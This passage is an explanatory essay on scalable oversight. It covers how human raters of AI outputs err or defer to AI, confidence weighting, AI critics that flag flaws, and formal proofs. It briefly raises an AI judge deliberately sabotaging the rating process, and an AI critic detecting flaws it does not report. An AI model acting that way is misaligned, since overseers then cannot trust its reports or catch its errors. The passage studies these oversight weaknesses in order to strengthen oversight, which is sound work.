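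Developers seldom know p, so they may have to use people's stated confidence instead. In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to verdicts a person is unsure of, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to combining people's judgements with an AI system's.

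Weighting votes by confidence slightly improved majority verdicts in the debates of Carro and colleagues, but it can make verdicts less accurate. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, people without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. Weighting their votes by confidence would have given the worst verdicts the most influence. With feedback, the most confident verdicts were much more accurate. A developer should therefore check overseers' calibration on questions with known answers before weighting their votes by confidence.

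Weights also can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, averaging 5.5 people per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. A majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if errors had been independent and all sentences equally hard, so many people evidently went wrong on the same sentences.

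Discussion can help when one person has an argument that the others can check, as happened with the four-card problem. Irving and Askell suggest trying structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. UK AISI lists discussion before rating as an open question. But people who have talked to one another no longer make independent errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Recording each person's verdict before the discussion would preserve the independent answers and show where people disagree. If all five people share a bias, though, they will agree from the start and have no disagreement to discuss.

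UK AISI also asks whether giving judges more time to reflect is worth getting fewer labels. Doubling the time per answer roughly halves the number of labels, but that would be worthwhile if the extra time removed a mistake the judges share.

Adding an AI judge may help more than adding another person. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. This benefit may shrink in AI oversight if the AI judge resembles the system it is checking and makes the same mistakes.

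### Critics that look for flaws

A developer can use an AI system to point out flaws for people to check, instead of giving it a vote. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Some people wrote summaries with deliberate flaws that were hard to spot, and others looked for the flaws. Those who searched alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw eight AI-written criticisms of the summary found it 45% of the time.

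People didn't accept every criticism. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted group's. But the AI systems seemed to detect more bad answers than they could describe, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. An overseer who relies on such a system won't hear about the problems it can detect but not describe.

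McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code and compared it with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than the critic did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, but also because they lacked some knowledge, for example of particular code libraries, and because some bugs were difficult. Selecting people for intelligence would do little to lengthen their reviews or improve their knowledge of a library.

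Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. They helped mainly by removing false or trivial comments, so the combined reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. Contractors who reviewed the answers the critic flagged, along with its criticism, found a serious problem in 24% of them. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic, they found a serious problem in 6%. Part of the difference may come from the critic selecting worse answers, which would itself be useful. However, the researchers warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which the AI system would then learn.

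### Dividing the work and showing the evidence

Jain and colleagues tested a way to use human judgement only where the AI is unsure. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed. Overall, it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, more than the human majority's 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. If people judge those sentences and the AI judges the rest, on which it was right about 92.4% of the time, the combined accuracy is

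(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

This slightly overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, so it would not help with errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of AI help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The table shows how often individuals were right when the AI's own verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

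| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people everything helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Quoted evidence was the only help that raised overall accuracy. People who saw two opposing AI arguments, as in a very short debate, did no better or worse than people without help, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

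When people who saw the quoted evidence judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But these people took part later than those who didn't see the evidence, and some had already done similar tasks, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Overseers appear to improve with practice. In a later round, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start, though the rise could partly reflect who took part again. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers may therefore need to withdraw or redesign aids as overseers improve.

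### How help becomes deference

Other research shows that people working with AI rarely do better than both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

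When people were better than the AI, the two working together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is concerned with, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same set-up for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
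|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people would have lost those four points if, for example, they had overruled the AI on 20% of reviews and been right on 40% of those. If this explanation is right, a more able person would gain from both judging better and knowing when to defer.

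A newer analysis covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers say this correlation doesn't establish a cause. They checked only small samples of the agents' work.

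The 2026 analysis also found that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself, but the explanations may not have helped them judge. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person alone is right 70% of the time, the person can gain 20 percentage points by accepting every answer. An explanation could therefore produce a large gain merely by persuading people to stop checking.

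Deferring to the AI can be a sensible response to the time that checking takes. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an overseer finds one error per 100 minutes of checking on average. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours. An overseer who is paid per answer has a strong incentive to stop checking, and the developer may not notice, because an overseer who approves everything is still right 99% of the time.

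Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A developer could also insert known errors to see which overseers are checking carefully. These errors would have to resemble real ones, or overseers might learn to catch only the inserted ones.

Keeping people involved can be worthwhile even when they lower average accuracy. Jain and colleagues argue that a future AI judge might deliberately sabotage the rating process, and that people have much more experience guarding against misconduct by other people than by AI. A developer might accept a few more ordinary mistakes in return for a separate check on the AI, which requires overseers who don't approve everything.

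### Giving people something easier to check

A developer can also avoid some human errors by asking people to judge less. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, however long the proof is. A person then only has to check that the proof is of the intended statement.

That check can still go wrong. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and an AI system proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that deletes the whole list also meets this condition, because an empty list is in order. The proven statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof can also depend on an impossible condition. Any claim is true of "every even prime number greater than 2", because there are none.

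Checking a short statement takes much less working memory than checking a long proof, but it requires specialised knowledge. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that n − 5 + 5 always equals n is therefore false, because n = 3 gives 5. A very intelligent reviewer who didn't know this rule could easily misread a statement that a less able but trained reviewer would understand.

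*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that much of the work of making AI safe can't take this form. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People judge well on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. It argues that safety research contains many fuzzy tasks of a more worrying kind, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

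Combining evidence is one example. Suppose each of ten AI-written papers doubles the odds that a new system is safe. A reviewer who began with even odds and treated the papers as independent would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and be 99.9% sure that the system is safe. But if all ten papers rest on the same untested assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would justify only 67% confidence. The reviewer might therefore be badly overconfident even after checking each paper and finding no fault.

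According to the paper, such errors will probably be harder to catch in AI-generated research. Training for human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Scientists usually correct bad judgements through later experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone corrects the assessment.

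Irving, who hoped for superjudges in 2019, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper considers selecting and training judges, designing better interfaces, and using structured methods such as Delphi, and concludes that these are "likely to be insufficient". It bases this conclusion on the general limits of human judgement, not on measurements of how much the methods improve verdicts on safety research. The methods could therefore still be worth using, even if they aren't enough.

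Dividing a fuzzy task into parts would help if people could judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but experts would still disagree about some parts. As a fallback, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested stopping AI systems from pretending to answer questions that people judge badly. For a safety assessment, this would mean delaying a system's release when reviewers can't tell whether the evidence is good enough.

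The 2026 paper proposes testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. Researchers would use the experts' verdicts as the answer key and could then measure how much a method improved the non-experts' judgements. If they also gave the non-experts reasoning tests, they could see whether the method helped less able people catch up or mainly helped those who were already good judges.
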